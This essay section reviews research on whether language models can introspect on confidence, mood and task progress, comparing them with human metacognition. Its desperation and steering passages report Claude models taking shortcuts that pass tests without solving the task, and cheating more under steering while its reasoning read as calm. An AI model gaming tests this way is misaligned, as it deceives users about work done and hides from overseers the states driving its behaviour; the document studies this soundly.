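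Training gives models a different way to learn about themselves, which may be an advantage over people. Steyvers and Peters report that feedback can make people's confidence better calibrated, but that there is no evidence it helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Fine-tuning can improve both in models, but the gains are narrow. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compared training on the kind of judgement used in the test with training on a different kind. For example, a model might be trained to rate its confidence in a single answer, then tested on choosing which of two questions it is more likely to get right. On one set of exam questions, training on the same kind of judgement raised the area-under-the-curve score from 0.57 to 0.72, while training on the other kind left it at 0.57.

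If the model had gained a general ability to inspect its knowledge, both judgements should have improved. It seems instead to have got better at one particular task. Human metacognition may be partly specialised too. According to Steyvers and Peters, judgements of perception, memory and thought rely on some shared processes and some separate ones, but nobody has yet made a full comparison of this kind for models.

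### The written record and borrowed words

A person who has spent an hour on a proof remembers some steps, forgets others, and may reconstruct the rest. A model that reasons in text can attend to every word it has written that still fits in its context, so it should be better than people at reporting some things about its work, such as how many approaches it has tried.

Readers can check a model's reports against its transcript, which also makes those reports less private. If a model says it has tried three approaches, a reader can confirm this from the transcript, and could have learned it without asking the model. But the transcript doesn't show all of the computation, so a model that says it double-checked may only be describing its text. A person who thinks aloud into a recorder would be in a similar position, since the recording would capture some of their thinking and they would have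 private access to perhaps a little more.

The comparison with human introspection is weakest for words about feelings. Children learn to say "I'm hungry" from other people, but they are sometimes hungry while learning it, and adults can correct them by checking the clock or offering food. A model learns to say "I'm frustrated" from text written by frustrated people or about frustrated characters, and it can use the phrase fluently whatever is happening in its own computation. If a model and a programmer describe a difficult bug in the same words, that is therefore almost no evidence that they share a state. An experimenter has to test whether the words vary with something inside the model.

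### Asking models to rate their mood

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tried this with four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They had models hold 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user about everyday matters such as meal planning. At every turn, they used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model for a rating from 0 to 9, for example of how happy it was at that moment. They compared these ratings with probe measurements of each state, taken from the model's hidden activations along a direction such as happy versus sad.

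The models tended to write the same digit again and again, so the researchers used the probabilities behind it:

expected rating = sum over the digits i from 0 to 9 of i × P(i)

A model that gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1 has an expected rating of 7.1. If the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4, the expected rating rises to 7.4, although 7 is still the most likely digit.

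In the first version of the paper, a small Llama model's ratings correlated with the probes at 0.40 to 0.76, depending on the state, and steering along a probe's direction moved the ratings as expected. In a larger Llama model, the probe accounted for up to 93% of the variation. Martorell and Bianchi concluded that numeric self-reports were a workable way to track a model's emotional states.

The latest version, *Don't Ask*, covers eight models with up to 27 billion parameters and comes close to the opposite conclusion. Steering still changes the ratings, so they have an internal cause. But asking the question changes the state that the probes measure, and the ratings mostly track the state after the question rather than the earlier state, which is the one a user wants to know about. Even the link with the later state may be weaker than it looks, because the probe measures the same run of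 the network that produces the digit and may partly detect the digit itself. Martorell and Bianchi now say that unless a self-report has been shown to track the earlier state, "it should not be used as a measure of that state".

The ratings were not very specific either. In six of the seven Llama and Gemma models, a rating was on average more closely associated with the probe for one of the other states than with the probe for the state being rated. The models' ratings of themselves were also associated with their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38 on a standardised scale), almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44). In larger models, ratings of self and user were somewhat more distinct, but the ratings didn't reflect the intended state any more closely. *AI Wellbeing* reports that several independent measures of a model's functional wellbeing agree more as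 models grow. The two findings are compatible, since those measures could all be picking up a general good or bad tone.

Asking people how they feel can change how they feel, so sensitivity to the question doesn't by itself set models apart. Still, the results are a reason for caution about progress reports. When a user interrupts a long task to ask whether it is going well, the reply may reflect the question's effect on the model more than how the work was going just before. Nobody has run the same before-and-after comparison on progress reports, and the models in this study are far smaller than the ones people use for such tasks.

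### Desperation in a failing task

Carver and Scheier held that slow progress feels bad, and research on Claude has found a signal with a somewhat similar pattern. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's hidden states for each emotion and removed directions that varied strongly in emotionally neutral text, which left one vector per emotion. The main dimension along which these vectors differ correlated with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (0.81), and the next correlated with ratings of how intense they are (0.66).

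Anthropic's summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a task in which Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers faster than was possible. The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger after each failure. It peaked when Claude considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and fell once the shortcut passed. *Emotion Probes*, notes on the system card for Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar rise as that model failed repeatedly, then a drop when it committed to a shortcut.

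Mythos Preview's signal is the closest thing in a language model to a human feeling that work is going badly. It arises during the work and changes with the results. But it would be a poor measure of progress, because it fell when the tests passed even though the function still didn't do what the user wanted. If the signal drops as soon as the model settles on a shortcut, before any test has run, it follows what the model expects rather than what it has achieved. Fernández Velasco and Loev say the same of human feelings about progress, but one observation of this kind can't confirm that the two work alike.

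What the vector represents is also disputed. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't separate an emotion from the situations that usually go with it, since stories about desperate people are also about deadlines and dwindling options. This matters less for judging how a task is going than for the comparison with people. A representation of "many failures and few options left" would be at least as useful for judging progress as one of desperation, but a person can recognise a desperate situation without feeling desperate.

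*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) gives other reasons to doubt the likeness. In animals and people, an emotion reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, whereas Claude's vectors alter its output without any such wider change. The neural patterns behind a human emotion also vary from one occasion to the next, unlike Claude's uniform vectors. Claude also has no bodily responses such as a racing heart or tight stomach. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found no lasting emotional state. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including that of a character in a story, though the model can look back at earlier ones through attention. If this is also true of the models that rated their moods, it would explain why asking about a mood so easily displaced it.

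### Whether the signals direct effort

People think for longer when they have a weak feeling of rightness, and reasoning models wrote more when steered towards low confidence. The two signals function similarly in this respect, which partly answers the objection that a model's signals don't affect how quickly it decides.

Anthropic reports that steering Claude towards the "desperate" emotion vector made it cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, and steering it towards "calm" made it cheat less. People under pressure cut corners too. But Claude's text didn't always show signs of the vectors' influence. When the researchers weakened the "calm" vector, Claude wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical.

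In these cases, a user who relied on the model's tone, or on a progress report in the same tone, would have missed a state that was changing its behaviour. People can also hide desperation, but they usually know they are hiding it. The experiment doesn't show whether Claude could have reported the state if asked.

A signal of this sort may be more general than a response to emotional language. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models that learned to navigate mazes made of emotionally neutral emoji, such as rulers and receipts. The researchers extracted one direction for rewarded moves and another for punished moves. The punishment direction made words about failure and impossibility more likely and aligned with negative emotions, and steering with it produced negative self-reports. The directions also distinguished right from wrong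 answers to mathematics and exam questions, even among answers with similar confidence.

They interpret this as an estimate, already present before the maze training, of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals. If they are right, this estimate is closer than anything in the work on confidence to a shared basis for outcome-directed and process-directed judgements. But reward in the maze depends on reaching a good tile, much as correctness depends on the answer given, so the experiment doesn't show that the estimate rises as a model gets closer to a goal it hasn't yet reached.

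### Does the human case lower the bar?

Defenders of model introspection can start from the finding that people judge what they know from cues. Cash and colleagues conclude from this that introspection isn't necessary for metacognition. If so, it would be unfair to dismiss a model's confidence report because the model inferred it, or because such reports are sometimes wrong. Requiring privileged access is also awkward, because a model that predicted its own success as poorly as Metcalfe and Wiebe's participants did on insight problems would count as evidence for the outsider view.

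Critics can reply that the cue-based theories explain why a feeling is accurate but take the feeling itself for granted. Koriat's participants had some sense of knowing the answer, and the dispute was about its source. With a model, whether any such state exists is also in question, and the wording of its reports can't settle this because people supplied the wording. Human failures don't strengthen the case for model introspection either. When people invented reasons for choosing a pair of stockings, psychologists took it as a failure of introspection, and a model that invents reasons has failed in the same way.

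Human introspective reports are often neither direct nor highly accurate, so a model's report need not be either to count as introspective. Evidence is still needed that an internal state caused the report, because a model can match behaviour and wording more easily than a person can. Cash and colleagues similarly caution about their own results that people and models may reach similar outcomes by different processes.

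Research on people also suggests that experimenters can get that evidence by changing a cue while keeping the correctness of the answer fixed, and seeing whether the judgement changes. They have done this with people by changing the timing of proposed solutions and, in effect, with Gemma by swapping hidden states. A comparable experiment on progress reports would steer a model along the welfare axis mid-task and ask how far it had got. It would also need to ask the model to assess another agent's log. If steering made both assessments more negative, the model would only have become more pessimistic in general, and its report on its own work would still have no separate cause.
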